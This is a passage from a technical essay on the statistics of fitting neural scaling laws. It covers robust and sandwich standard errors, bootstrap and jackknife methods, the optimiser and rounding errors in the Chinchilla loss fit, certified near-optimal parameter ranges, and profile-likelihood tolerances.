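Least-squares software avoids this particular mistake because it estimates the noise level from the residuals, but the mistake remains in models without a free noise level. In the earlier example of a Poisson model fitted to counts with mean 4 and variance 18, the usual standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{18/4} \approx 2.1$. Harmon and Hoff show that the sandwich variance in this case reduces to the sample variance of the counts, which is correct.

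The sandwich also works for fitting criteria that were not meant as likelihoods. Multiplying the criterion by 1,000 multiplies $A$ by 1,000 and $B$ by a million, so $A^{-1}BA^{-1}$ stays the same, while $A^{-1}$ alone shrinks 1,000-fold. This matters for the Huber loss, whose inverse Hessian has no meaning as a variance until someone specifies the noise scale. But when the Huber threshold is very small, few runs contribute to $A$. The second derivative of the loss is one for residuals inside the threshold and zero outside it, so for a straight line on log-log axes, $A$ depends only on the runs inside. With $\delta = 0.001$ and normal log-residuals with a standard deviation of around 1%, that is about 8% of the runs, or two or three out of 30. That is too few for a reliable standard error, and I expect resampling to do better.

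### Noise that changes across the range

For the slope of a least-squares line, the two variance formulas are short enough to compare directly. With $r_i$ for the residuals,

$$\text{usual: } \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2} \qquad\qquad \text{sandwich: } \frac{\sum r_i^2\,(x_i-\bar x)^2}{\big[\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2\big]^2}$$

The usual standard error formula assumes that the noise has the same variance in every run. The sandwich formula instead uses each run's own squared residual, and gives it more weight the further that run's input lies from the mean. Suppose a team trains many models at each of five compute levels, each level ten times the one before, and the noise is three times as large at some levels as at others.

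| Where the noise is three times as large | Correct standard error of the exponent, relative to the usual one |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.00 |
| At the largest level only | 1.27 |
| At the smallest and largest levels | 1.33 |
| At the middle level only | 0.62 |

The usual standard error can thus be too large or too small. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) proves that the ratio of the sandwich standard error to the usual one can in principle take any value from zero to infinity. In its regression of homelessness on six features of 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the sandwich standard errors ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the usual ones. For the share of industrial property, using the sandwich standard error reduced the ratio of the estimate to its standard error from 2.8 to 1.5, which made a seemingly clear association doubtful.

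A wrong curve also affects the sandwich standard error, which is computed from residuals that include the misfit. In the earlier example with five noiseless losses, the analyst leaves out the constant 1.8 and gets an exponent of 0.0385. Repeating the experiment at the same five compute levels would give exactly 0.0385 again, yet the sandwich standard error is 0.0028. Buja and colleagues explain that if the inputs are random draws, each new draw puts the runs on a different part of the curve and changes the slope, even without noise, and the sandwich includes this variation. Scaling researchers mostly choose their compute levels, so the sandwich overestimates how much their estimates would vary if they repeated the experiment.

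### White's information matrix test

Since $A$ and $B$ agree when the model is right, a large gap between their sample versions is evidence that the model is wrong. The test in White's 1982 paper collects the differences between corresponding entries, scales them by an estimate of their sampling variance, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. A model with five parameters has up to 15 distinct entries to compare.

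When the fitted model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the test detects skewness and tails that are too heavy or too light. The entry for the mean always matches, because the fitted variance equals the sample variance. The entry linking mean and variance matches only if the data have no skewness, and the entry for the variance matches only if the fourth moment divided by the squared variance equals three, as it does for a normal distribution. The test would therefore miss a non-normal distribution that met both conditions. In a regression, it also detects noise whose size varies with the inputs.

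The ratio of the sandwich standard error to the usual one is much less sensitive to a wrong curve. In the example with the missing constant, the fitted exponent is about a quarter of the true one, yet the sandwich standard error is only 10% larger than the usual one if both formulas divide by the number of runs. Buja and colleagues propose a test of this ratio, one coefficient at a time. By their large-sample formula, the gap would be significant at the 5% level only with about 100 runs, even with no noise. A plot of the five residuals shows the problem immediately, since the first and last are positive and the three between them are negative.

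Passing such a test is weak evidence even about the standard errors. In the Los Angeles data, the usual standard errors for two of the coefficients were too small by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5, but with 505 tracts the test found neither discrepancy significant. Failing the test is also hard to interpret, because heavy-tailed noise of constant size can cause a rejection even when the exponent and its usual standard error are both sound.

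White's test is also known to reject correct models far too often in small samples. Its scaling depends on high powers of the residuals, so a few extreme observations largely determine it, and the chi-squared distribution approximates the test statistic poorly until the sample is large. In 1994 Joel Horowitz showed in simulations that the bootstrap largely fixes this. The analyst simulates many data sets from the fitted model, refits the model to each, and computes the test statistic each time. Because the model is true in these simulations, the 95th percentile of the simulated statistics can replace the chi-squared cutoff. This brings the rate of false rejections close to the intended 5%, but it doesn't help the test detect a missing constant.

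### Resampling runs or resampling residuals

The bootstrap described earlier, which draws whole runs with replacement, keeps each loss with its own size and compute. The residual bootstrap instead fits the curve, adds a randomly chosen residual to each fitted value, and refits. This assumes that the curve is right and that the noise is the same everywhere, since a residual from a small run may land on a large one. If the curve omits a constant, the residual bootstrap treats the resulting misfit as noise and scatters it at random across the runs.

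Buja and colleagues show that the sandwich is the limit of the whole-observation bootstrap as the resample size goes to infinity, with the spread rescaled to match. The two usually agree well, and in the Los Angeles data they were within 6% of each other. *Models as Approximations — Part II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) extends the result from straight lines to other fits, including maximum likelihood and the Huber loss, but only for independent observations. Unlike the sandwich, the bootstrap gives estimates that vary slightly with the random draws, but it can also give asymmetric intervals, which suit parameters such as a doubling time.

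Using a robust loss does not make the standard errors robust to a wrong model. When Buja and colleagues ran a standard robust regression on the Los Angeles data, the software's standard error for the most important variable was less than a third of the bootstrap's.

Resampling whole runs can be unreliable when few of them are large. If two of 30 runs are much bigger than the rest, about one resample in eight contains neither, and the refit has to extrapolate from the smaller runs, which can produce extreme parameter values. A residual bootstrap keeps every compute level in every resample, so it is the better choice if there is good independent evidence that the curve is correct and the noise is constant. The wild bootstrap is a compromise that leaves each residual at its own run and randomly flips its sign. It also keeps every compute level and allows the noise to vary between them, but it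 still treats any misfit as noise.

### Models from one laboratory, tasks from one family

All of these formulas so far count every observation as independent. Models from one laboratory share data, code and staff, and tasks from one family share the skills they require, so their errors tend to move together. Suppose $m$ observations each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their mean is the sum of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, divided by $m^2$:

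$$\text{var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

Clustering multiplies the variance by the term in brackets. With groups of 4 and a correlation of 0.5, that term is 2.5, so standard errors grow by a factor of $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.6$. Forty models from ten laboratories would then give as precise an estimate of the mean as 16 independent models.

For a slope, the inflation also depends on how the inputs are grouped. If each laboratory trained all its models at one scale, the full factor applies. If each trained models across the whole range, a shared error shifts all its losses together and mostly cancels out of the slope. With groups of equal size, $\rho$ in the bracket is multiplied by the correlation of the inputs within a group. If the input correlation is 0.2, the standard error grows by a factor of only 1.14.

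The cluster-robust sandwich estimator does not require an estimate of $\rho$. It sums the scores within each group before squaring them, so that shared errors accumulate. Its accuracy depends on the number of groups rather than the number of observations, and with few groups it can be very inaccurate. Hansen (2025), in *Jackknife Standard Errors for Clustered Regression*, proves that the worst-case coverage of the conventional interval is zero, even with normal errors. Suppose, for example, that only one laboratory uses a certain training method, and the regression includes an indicator for that method. Least squares makes this laboratory's residuals sum to zero, so the laboratory adds nothing to the estimated variance, even though the method's effect is estimated entirely from its models.

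Hansen recommends a jackknife instead. The analyst leaves out one group at a time, refits, and adds up the squared changes in the estimate. Hansen's version of this variance is never too small on average, whatever the group sizes or correlations. Some software skips any group whose removal makes a coefficient impossible to estimate, as in the example of the single laboratory. Hansen shows that skipping groups loses the guarantee, and uses a generalised inverse to include them all. The proofs still assume that the regression line is correct, so the guarantee survives wrong assumptions about the noise but not a missing constant.

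Some statisticians prefer to avoid robust standard errors. *A debate about robust standard errors* (2017), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, favours modelling the clustering and unequal variances directly. This has some appeal for AI data, because the size of the laboratory effect is often interesting in itself. But data from five laboratories provide little information about how such effects are distributed, so the answer will depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

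### How far to trust these results with 10 to 50 data points

In small samples, the sandwich variance estimate is too small on average because runs at the ends of the range pull the fitted line towards themselves, which shrinks their residuals. With five equally spaced runs, the squared residual at either end averages 40% of the noise variance, and the end runs affect the slope most. The jackknife estimate is too large on average. The table assumes a correct straight line, constant independent noise and equal numbers of runs at five levels. Each entry is the square root of the ratio of the average estimated variance to the true variance.

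| Number of runs | Sandwich without correction | Jackknife, leaving out one run at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.68 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

By 50 runs the choice hardly matters, but this is a favourable case. Scaling experiments usually have many small runs and few large ones. In an experiment with 16 runs, eight at the lowest level, then four, two, one and one, the largest run accounts for 41% of the variance of the estimated exponent. The sandwich estimator bases that share on a single squared residual. If that residual happened to be near zero, the exponent would look much more certain than it is.

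The sandwich estimate also varies from sample to sample, which lowers coverage further and doesn't show up in averages. In one simulation, Harmon and Hoff fitted a regression through the origin to data whose noise grew with the input. Nominal 95% intervals covered the true slope about 82% of the time with 10 observations, and coverage improved as the sample grew towards 100. Coverage was worse for joint regions for several parameters, which is a concern for a five-parameter scaling law. Harmon and Hoff's remedy is to keep the unknown parameter in the variance formula, instead of plugging in its estimate, and search for the values that can't be rejected. This brought coverage close to 95% in their one-parameter examples.

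A simpler correction widens the interval by using a Student t distribution with few degrees of freedom. Imbens and Kolesar recommend routinely calculating the degrees of freedom with a method by Bell and McCaffrey, and Hansen adapts the idea to the jackknife. With four degrees of freedom, for example, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96.

An analyst with 50 independent runs spread fairly evenly over the range can reasonably rely on sandwich or bootstrap standard errors. With 10 to 20 runs, or with fewer than about ten groups of any size, the jackknife with a t correction is safer, and it is worth checking which single run or group moves the estimate most. White's test is of little use at these sample sizes because, even with bootstrap cutoffs, it would miss most of the errors that matter for a forecast.

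### A correct standard error for the wrong parameter

In a 2006 essay, reprinted as *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009), the statistician David Freedman argued that the sandwich estimator is rarely useful. If the model is nearly correct, so are the usual standard errors, and the sandwich adds little. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may get the variance right, but this is "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter," and that parameter probably means nothing, except perhaps as a descriptive statistic.

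The dilemma leaves out a common case, where the noise model is badly wrong but the parameter is still the one the analyst wants. In the example of the 25 repeated runs, that parameter was the mean loss. The same happens when the curve is right but the observations are clustered, and the sandwich estimator then corrects a serious error in the parameter's interval. Freedman's objection is strongest when the curve itself is wrong.

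Buja and colleagues reply that even then the parameter isn't wrong and only needs a useful interpretation. They show that a least-squares slope is a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of observations, with weights proportional to the squared distance between their inputs. In the example with the missing constant, the five runs form ten pairs. The exponents between neighbouring runs fall from 0.054 at the bottom of the range to 0.025 at the top, and the fitted 0.0385 is the weighted average over all ten pairs. That average is a legitimate summary of how the loss fell over the range, and its standard error is useful in the like-for-like comparisons of training methods described earlier.

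For someone who extrapolates, Freedman's argument is the stronger one. None of the ten pairs includes a run beyond the sampled range. The power law's forecast of 1.72 at a million times the starting compute has a 95% sandwich interval of 1.64 to 1.82, which excludes the true loss of 1.95. If the team had trained ten models at each level instead of one, the interval would have narrowed to 1.69 to 1.75 but would still have been centred on the wrong value.

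A forecaster can still use the sandwich interval as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. If it is already too wide to decide between two training budgets, allowing for errors in the curve will rarely make the decision easier. If it is narrow, the forecaster still has to find out how far the curve could be wrong beyond the data, and no standard error computed from the fitted runs measures this.

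## Checking that the best fit was found and is unique

The derivation of the sandwich covariance assumed that the optimiser had reached the maximum of the likelihood. If it stopped short, the standard error doesn't apply to the analyst's estimate, and the residuals can show a pattern that the formula didn't cause. In Hoffmann and colleagues' direct fit of $L(N,D)$, the optimiser stopped early, and nobody noticed for two years. That fit put the exponent for the best model size at 0.46, while their first two methods gave 0.50 and 0.49. The best model size seemed to grow more slowly at high compute, and they thought the direct fit gave a lower exponent because the Huber loss was treating the small runs as outliers and following the large ones. The slowdown may be real, but the early stop is a simpler explanation for the gap.

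A different problem arises when the fitting loss is flat. Two analysts can fit the same formula to the same runs, get different exponents, and conclude that the formula is wrong, even though both sets of parameter values fit the runs about equally well. Refitting takes almost no compute compared with training another model, so it makes sense to rule out both problems before changing the formula.

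### Searching from a grid of starting points

The standard procedure comes from the Chinchilla paper. It replaces the coefficients by their logarithms, $a = \log A$, $b = \log B$ and $e = \log E$, which keeps the coefficients positive and brings the fitted values to similar sizes. It then minimises the Huber loss of the log-residuals with L-BFGS, a local search method that moves downhill from a starting point, using the slope of the loss and an estimate of its curvature from recent steps, until a stopping rule ends the search. To avoid poor local minima, Hoffmann and colleagues ran the search from 4,500 starting points, covering every combination of five values each for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $e$ and six each for $a$ and $b$, and kept the result with the lowest Huber loss.

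*Skaling* (2026) gives several reasons why this can still fail. The parameters have very different scales, which makes the problem badly conditioned for methods like L-BFGS. The fitting loss is very flat, so an optimiser tends to halt early, especially if it approximates the gradient by finite differences. The parameters also compensate for one another, so if $E$ is too low, the other coefficients shift and the fit looks nearly the same.

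The optimizer's stopping rule caused the Chinchilla error. SciPy, the Python library that most analysts use for this, by default stops L-BFGS when no component of the slope exceeds $10^{-5}$. (It also stops when a step barely lowers the loss.) With a Huber threshold of 0.001, one run can contribute at most 0.001 times the derivative of its log-prediction to the slope. For the parameter $e$ that derivative is $E/L$, about 0.75, so each run contributes at most 0.00075. If the analyst averages the Huber losses over 240 runs, the slope with respect to $e$ can't exceed 0.00075 either. It then meets the stopping rule once the upward and downward contributions cancel to within about 1.3%, which is an imbalance of three runs. If the analyst adds up the losses instead, every slope is 240 times larger, so the contributions must cancel 240 times more closely. The summed and averaged losses have the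 same minimum, but the optimizer may stop before reaching it when the losses are averaged.

### How the Chinchilla fit went wrong

The original team had not released its losses as a table, so Besiroglu and colleagues rebuilt them from a scatter plot in the paper. The plot was a vector graphic, which stores the coordinates of each point. A point's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01, since the colour scale had only 256 shades. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs and excluded five, which had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per weight and losses up to 70% above those of other runs with similar compute. They refitted the same formula to the remaining 240.

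| | Published, rounded | Published, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.4 |
| $\beta$ | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Log-likelihood on the 240 runs | 562 | 838 | 880 |
| Mean size of log-residual | 1.8% | 0.56% | 0.47% |
| Best tokens per weight at Gopher's compute | 93 | 59 | 18 |

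The unrounded values were in comments in the paper's source file. The last two rows are calculated from the others. With a very small Huber threshold, the log-likelihood of $n$ runs is close to $-n(1+\log 2m)$, where $m$ is the mean absolute log-residual. The token ratios come from minimising each formula at $6ND = 5.76\times10^{23}$. The 70 and 20 tokens quoted earlier are round figures from Besiroglu and colleagues. The refit agrees with the 20 tokens per weight used to train Chinchilla and with the first two methods, although the parabolas in the second method have a separate bias. In the refit, the exponent for the best model size is 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018.

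One of the two causes of the poor fit was rounding. Cutting $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 multiplies the data term by $D^{0.0049}$, which is 1.13 at $D = 10^{11}$ tokens. The data term there is about 0.30, so the formula predicts a loss 0.04 too high, which accounts for most of the 1.8% in the table. Because $\log D$ is about 25, a small error in the exponent changes the term by a fraction about 25 times as large. Writing the term as $B'/(D/10^{10})^{\beta}$ avoids most of this, because the same rounding would then change the prediction at $10^{11}$ tokens by about 1% of the data term.

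The other cause was the early stop. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the lead authors, confirmed that the team had averaged the Huber losses instead of adding them, which made the optimiser stop before it converged. This error is much harder to see in the residual plots, where correcting the rounding closes most of the visible gap between the fits. But the log-likelihoods still differ by 42. The likelihood ratio test compares twice that, 84, with a 95% cutoff of 11 for five parameters, so the difference is far larger than chance could produce. The remaining difference also more than triples the recommended number of tokens per weight.

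The mistake matters less in practice than you would expect from the ratio. Under the refitted formula, splitting Gopher's compute at 59 tokens per weight gives a loss only 0.003 above the best possible, and the best split would reach that same loss with about 11% less compute. The mistake matters more for other uses of the formula. For example, researchers have based theoretical explanations of scaling on the published exponents, and the refit changed $\beta$ from 0.28 to 0.37.

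The refit also has weaknesses. When the five discarded runs are put back, $\beta$ rises to 0.45 and its standard error more than doubles, to 0.054. The paper's appendix still lists 0.512 as the exponent for model size for that fit, but the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ beside it imply 0.57. Besiroglu and colleagues also find that at $10^{26}$ operations or more, their fit is consistent with from 4 to 40 tokens per weight.

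### An interval fifty times too narrow

The published interval should have raised suspicion before anyone rebuilt the data. The original team estimated the uncertainty by refitting the formula to 100 random samples, each containing 80% of the runs. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the exponent were 0.454 and 0.455. The unrounded parameters give an exponent of $0.2849/(0.3392+0.2849) = 0.4565$, which is outside that interval.

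A standard error of 0.018 implies an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times the published width. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so a width of 0.001 would need $50^2 = 2{,}500$ times as many runs, or $240 \times 2{,}500 = 600{,}000$. (Besiroglu and colleagues print this product as $240 \times 2116$, which is only about 508,000, because 2116 is the square of 46, the ratio of the widths before rounding.) Either number is far more than the 400 to 500 models the team trained. The sampling scheme can explain little of the gap between the widths. If each 80% sample was drawn without replacement, the samples overlap so much that the estimates vary only half as much as they should, which still leaves a factor of about 25.

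According to Borgeaud, the optimiser also stopped too early on each resample, so the parameters hardly moved from their starting values and the 100 estimates came out nearly identical.

A second team has since recovered the data with software that reads plotted values directly from the drawing instructions in a PDF (Sun and Xiao, 2026, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*). They applied it to the Chinchilla paper's IsoFLOP curves, which show the losses of models of different sizes trained with the same compute. That figure has a numerical axis for the loss, so they didn't have to read it from a colour. Their 115 runs give an exponent of about 0.50 and an interval about 0.045 wide. This width matches the earlier one closely partly by luck, since they had about half as many runs and followed the original team's resampling protocol. But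 the result addresses the objection that noise from reading the colours had widened the interval.

Sun and Xiao offer another explanation for the narrow interval. They could reproduce it by warm-starting each resample, which means starting the search from the fit to the full data instead of refitting independently. Analysts often do this to save time. A warm start alone shouldn't affect the result if the optimiser runs to the minimum, unless there are several minima. It narrows the interval when the optimiser also stops too early.

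Suppose the averaged fitting loss has a curvature of $2\times10^{-4}$ along its flattest direction. At a distance $d$ from the minimum, its slope is $2\times10^{-4}\,d$, which is below SciPy's gradient tolerance of $10^{-5}$ whenever $d$ is less than 0.05. The optimizer would return the starting point unchanged for any resample whose minimum lies within 0.05 of that point. Summing the losses of 240 runs instead of averaging them reduces that distance to 0.0002.

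The two explanations are therefore compatible, since in both the refits barely moved. I give more weight to Borgeaud's, because he was there and because early stopping also accounts for the wrong central value. Warm starts from a fully converged fit would have given a narrow interval around 0.50, not around 0.455. The bootstrap by Besiroglu and colleagues also supports his explanation. They dropped the grid of starting points for their 4,000 refits but used an optimiser that came very close to the minimum, and their interval was wide.

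### Other fits as good as the standard one

Mlodozeniec and Frei ran the standard fitting procedure from 3,125 starting points on four published data sets with 81 to 149 runs each, including versions of the Chinchilla and Llama 3 experiments. They then searched for other parameter settings that fit the data at least as well as the one the procedure returned, and picked out those with the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest training compute. The two resulting curves differ by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set, in the compute they predict is needed to reach the same target loss.

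That range reflects both poor optimisation and real ambiguity in the data, as the paper acknowledges. The standard fits have a fitting loss 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. When a standard fit is well above the minimum, many settings that a better optimiser would have rejected will match its loss. More starting points do not reliably help. On the Llama 3 data, a grid of 32 starts found a lower loss than the grid of 3,125.

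Some of the excess probably comes from the stopping rule again. The paper's version of the standard procedure minimises the averaged Huber loss with SciPy's default settings, the same kind of setup that let the Chinchilla fit stop early. On the 240 rebuilt Chinchilla runs, the lowest averaged loss is only about $4\times10^{-6}$, so even an excess of 180% would be less than $10^{-5}$ in absolute terms, small enough that a search with default tolerances could stop before removing it. *Skaling* reports that two very different optimisers reach equally good fits when properly set up. The first is L-BFGS with exact derivatives and basin-hopping, which repeatedly jumps from the best point found so far and searches again. The second is CMA-ES, which uses no derivatives and adapts a cloud of trial points. This agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that no better fit exists.

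### Proving that no better fit exists

Mlodozeniec and Frei obtain such a proof with a method called branch and bound. It divides the parameter space into boxes, calculates a lower bound on the fitting loss in each box, and discards the box if a known fit has a loss below that bound. It then splits each remaining box in two and repeats the process. The search ends when the lowest bound among the remaining boxes is within a chosen tolerance of the loss of the best fit found.

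To get a bound for a whole box, they rewrite the formula so that every parameter pushes the prediction in the same direction. Let $x_{\min}$ be the smallest value of an input in the data. For a law with one input, define

$$s = \log\frac{x}{x_{\min}}, \qquad K = A\,x_{\min}^{-\alpha}, \qquad r = e^{-\alpha}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad L = E + K\,r^{s}$$

In the new form, raising $E$, $K$ or $r$ never lowers the predicted loss, since $s$ is never negative in the data. The original form lacks this property, because a larger $\alpha$ lowers the prediction for $x > 1$ while a larger $A$ raises it. In the new form, every prediction from parameters in the box therefore lies between the prediction with all three parameters at their lowest values in the box and the prediction with all three at their highest.

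In the earlier example, $L = 1.8 + 1.2\,C^{-0.15}$ with five runs, one box to search has $E$ between 1.0 and 1.2, $K$ between 1.2 and 1.4, and $r$ between 0.80 and 0.85. At 100 times the smallest compute, $s = 4.6$, and predictions in this box range from $1.0 + 1.2 \times 0.80^{4.6} \approx 1.43$ to $1.2 + 1.4 \times 0.85^{4.6} \approx 1.86$. The observed loss is 2.40, so every setting in the box has a log-residual of at least $\log(2.40/1.86) \approx 0.25$ on this run, which gives a Huber loss of at least $2.5\times10^{-4}$. Even if the other four runs fitted perfectly, the average Huber loss would be at least $5\times10^{-5}$. If the search has already found a fit with an average of $10^{-5}$, it can discard the whole box after two evaluations of the formula.

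The same bounds give the range of forecasts. One search finds the highest forecast by processing the boxes in descending order of the highest loss each could predict at the target scale. It stops at the first box that lies entirely within the near-optimal set, allowing a little slack. A second search finds the lowest forecast.

The method's guarantee applies only within the parameter ranges that the analyst declares at the start. For a five-parameter law, the work grows in the worst case as the inverse fifth power of the tolerance. Finding a certified best fit with five parameters is still practical, but certifying the range of forecasts at tight tolerances was beyond the study's computing budget. The factors of 14 to 146 therefore come from a local search with 20 starting points per data set. A local search can miss extreme settings, so the true ranges for the stated criterion could be wider.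 For three-parameter laws, the certified range is quick to compute, and each search in the paper's example took at most 45 seconds.

### A 1% tolerance is not a confidence level

That example is the synthetic one with the 74.6-fold difference in compute between two near-optimal fits. A band of all fits within 1% of the lowest fitting loss is not a reliable measure of uncertainty, because the significance of a 1% difference depends on the number of runs. A profile likelihood shows what tolerance to use instead.

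Let $\varphi$ be the quantity the analyst cares about, such as the predicted loss of the next run. For each possible value of $\varphi$, find the best fit among all settings that predict that value, and record its log-likelihood $\ell_p(\varphi)$. This function is the profile likelihood. If the model is right and the sample is large, a 95% confidence interval consists of all values with

$$2\,\big[\ell(\hat\theta) - \ell_p(\varphi)\big] \le 3.84$$

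where 3.84 is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The noise level is usually unknown, so the analyst fits it too, as Besiroglu and colleagues did by adding a scale parameter to the Huber density. With a threshold as small as 0.001, the Huber loss is nearly proportional to the sum of absolute log-residuals, $S$, and the log-likelihood becomes $-n\log S$ plus a constant. The condition is then $S \le S_{\min}\,e^{1.92/n}$. For least squares, the sum of squares may rise by a factor of $e^{3.84/n}$.

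| Runs | 95% tolerance, least squares | 95% tolerance, Huber | Confidence level of a 1% tolerance, Huber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 21% | 34% |
| 30 | 14% | 6.6% | 56% |
| 81 | 4.9% | 2.4% | 80% |
| 240 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 97% |

A 1% tolerance is much too strict when there are few runs. The synthetic example has ten observations, so its 1% band would be about a 34% interval even if the formula were right, and the 95% band would be wider. With many runs, a large excess over the minimum is enough to reject a fit. The published Chinchilla parameters, before rounding, have a sum of absolute log-residuals 19% above the minimum. An excess that large would still fall inside the 95% interval with ten runs, but with 240 runs it amounts to a log-likelihood gap of 42, which rules the parameters out.

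The four published data sets have 81 to 149 runs, so their 95% tolerances are between 1.3% and 2.4%. Wherever the standard fit exceeded the minimum by much more than that, the range of forecasts includes some from settings outside the 95% confidence region. Mlodozeniec and Frei are right that reporting a single fit hides the alternatives, but the factors of 14 to 146 shouldn't be read as confidence intervals. Their algorithm can produce a confidence interval without modification if the analyst sets its tolerance from the likelihood, because the range of forecasts over all settings whose likelihood is above the cutoff is the profile interval.

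The cutoff of 3.84 depends on the noise model. If the runs are correlated, or the noise has a different shape from the one assumed, the analyst can multiply 3.84 by the ratio of the sandwich variance to the usual variance for the forecast. With ten runs and three parameters, the sum of squares can rise by 80% under the exact least-squares calculation for normal noise, compared with 47% under the 3.84 cutoff.

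No choice of tolerance protects against a wrong formula, as the synthetic example shows. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated its data from two joined power laws, with exponents of 0.47 and 0.33 and no floor, then fitted a single power law with a floor. The noise was 2%, which should leave absolute log-residuals of about 1.6% on average, but the lowest fitting loss, $5.92\times10^{-5}$, corresponds to about 6%. At 300 times the largest training compute, the certified band runs from 0.120 to 0.239, while the true value is 0.045. The band is wide but still misses the true value by a factor of more than two, because every near-optimal fit attributes the curve's flattening to a floor.

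### A correct formula can have a wide near-optimal set

A wide near-optimal set is not necessarily a symptom of misspecification. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that even when the power law holds exactly, uncertainty about the exponent makes the forecast less certain the further it extends beyond the data. Estimating the floor adds uncertainty, which is tied to the uncertainty in the other two parameters.

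The running example shows how large the effect can be. The true loss is again $1.8 + 1.2\,C^{-0.15}$, and the analyst fits the correct formula, $E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$. There are 25 runs, five at each of five compute levels, which are evenly spaced on a log scale from the smallest level to 100 times that level. The noise has a known standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.027, about 1% of the loss. To see the typical result, assume that the noise averages out at each level. The analyst fixes $\alpha$ at a wrong value and fits $E$ and $A$.

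| Fixed exponent | Best floor $E$ | Rise in sum of squares, in units of $\sigma^2$ | Predicted loss at 10,000 times the smallest compute | Compute needed for a loss of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.05 | 3.4 | 1.98 | 670 |
| 0.15 (true) | 1.80 | 0 | 2.10 | 1,500 |
| 0.22 | 2.07 | 3.3 | 2.20 | 9,100 |

Both wrong exponents are within the 95% cutoff of $3.84\,\sigma^2$. A higher exponent makes the curve fall faster at first, but a higher floor compensates, so neither curve differs from the true one by more than about 0.5% within the sampled range. Yet their estimates of the compute needed for a loss of 2.2, which is only moderately below the 2.40 of the largest runs, differ by a factor of nearly 14. For a loss of 2.1, one curve gives 2,100 times the smallest compute and the other gives about 12 million times.

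This analyst is already using the correct formula, so trying another would not help, but widening the range of compute would. Spreading the same 25 runs over a 10,000-fold range instead of a hundredfold one would make the interval for the exponent roughly a third as wide. Getting the same improvement without widening the range would take more than 200 runs. The large runs cost far more, so the cheaper choice depends on the budget.

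### The checks to run

1. Add up the fitting losses instead of averaging them, supply exact derivatives, and restart the optimiser from its own answer with a stopping tolerance a thousand times smaller. If the parameters move by an appreciable fraction of a standard error, the first fit had not converged.

2. Repeat the fit from a few hundred random starting points and with a different kind of optimiser. Record how many searches end at the lowest loss. If only one does, there may well be a lower minimum that none of them found. For a law with three parameters, or an expensive decision, use branch and bound. (Variable projection, which solves for the coefficients directly, makes the search easier for squared errors in the raw loss but not for the log-residual Huber loss.)

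3. Simulate losses from the fitted formula at the same inputs, with realistic noise, and run the whole procedure on them. If it can't recover the parameters that generated the data, look at whether the search failed or the data were too weak: compare the fitting loss it found with the fitting loss at the true parameters. A higher loss than at the truth means that the search failed.

4. In a bootstrap, run every refit to convergence, and repeat some of them from distant starting points. Then work out how many runs an interval of the reported width would require, as in the calculation that gave 600,000.

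5. Recompute the fitting loss from the parameters exactly as printed in the paper. This takes a minute and would have caught the rounding of $\beta$.

6. Compute the profile likelihood of the forecast itself, because two settings with very different exponents may still agree about the next run. If the 95% interval is too wide for the decision, train models over a wider range before considering a new formula. If it is narrow and the residuals still show a pattern, the optimiser is no longer a likely explanation, and the analyst can turn to the inputs.

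## Checking the inputs and the fitting shortcuts

Even a fully converged optimiser can only find the best parameters for the data it is given. Researchers disagree about which weights to count in the model's size $N$, and a miscount can change the fitted exponent. Replacing the full formula with simpler fits as a shortcut can also change the exponent.

### A constant added to every parameter count

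Suppose the size penalty is exactly $A/N^{\alpha}$, but the analyst records every model as having $N + c$ weights. The exponent that the data show at a given size is the slope of the log penalty against the log of the recorded count, with its sign reversed:

$$-\frac{d\log(A N^{-\alpha})}{d\log(N+c)} = \alpha\,\frac{N+c}{N}$$

With $c$ at 20 million and $\alpha = 0.35$, this local exponent is 0.52 for a model with 42 million weights and 0.35 for one with 16 billion, so no single exponent fits both ends of the range. I fitted a least-squares line to the log penalties of five sizes, evenly spaced on a log scale between those two, and got an exponent of 0.37. The residuals, from the smallest model to the largest, are 0.04, −0.03, −0.03, −0.01 and 0.02.

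A missing loss floor produces the same pattern of residuals, positive at both ends and negative in between. An analyst might well add a floor, or raise an existing one, when the problem comes from the parameter count.

### Three ways to count Chinchilla's weights

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts don't match its description of the models. They recomputed the size of all 50 listed models from details such as the number of layers and the width. With the standard formula, every result differed from the published count, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. Counting five attention matrices per layer instead of the usual four reproduced 44 of the 50 published counts.

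They then refitted the loss formula with each of the three sets of counts, using the code that Besiroglu and colleagues wrote for their refit. None of the five parameters changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per weight. This is not very surprising, even with a 15% error, because the gap between the published count and the standard one changes little with model size, from 5% above the standard count for the smallest model to 8% above it for the largest. Across a 360-fold range of sizes, that drift is equivalent to raising $N$ to the power 1.005, which would change an exponent of 0.350 to 0.348.

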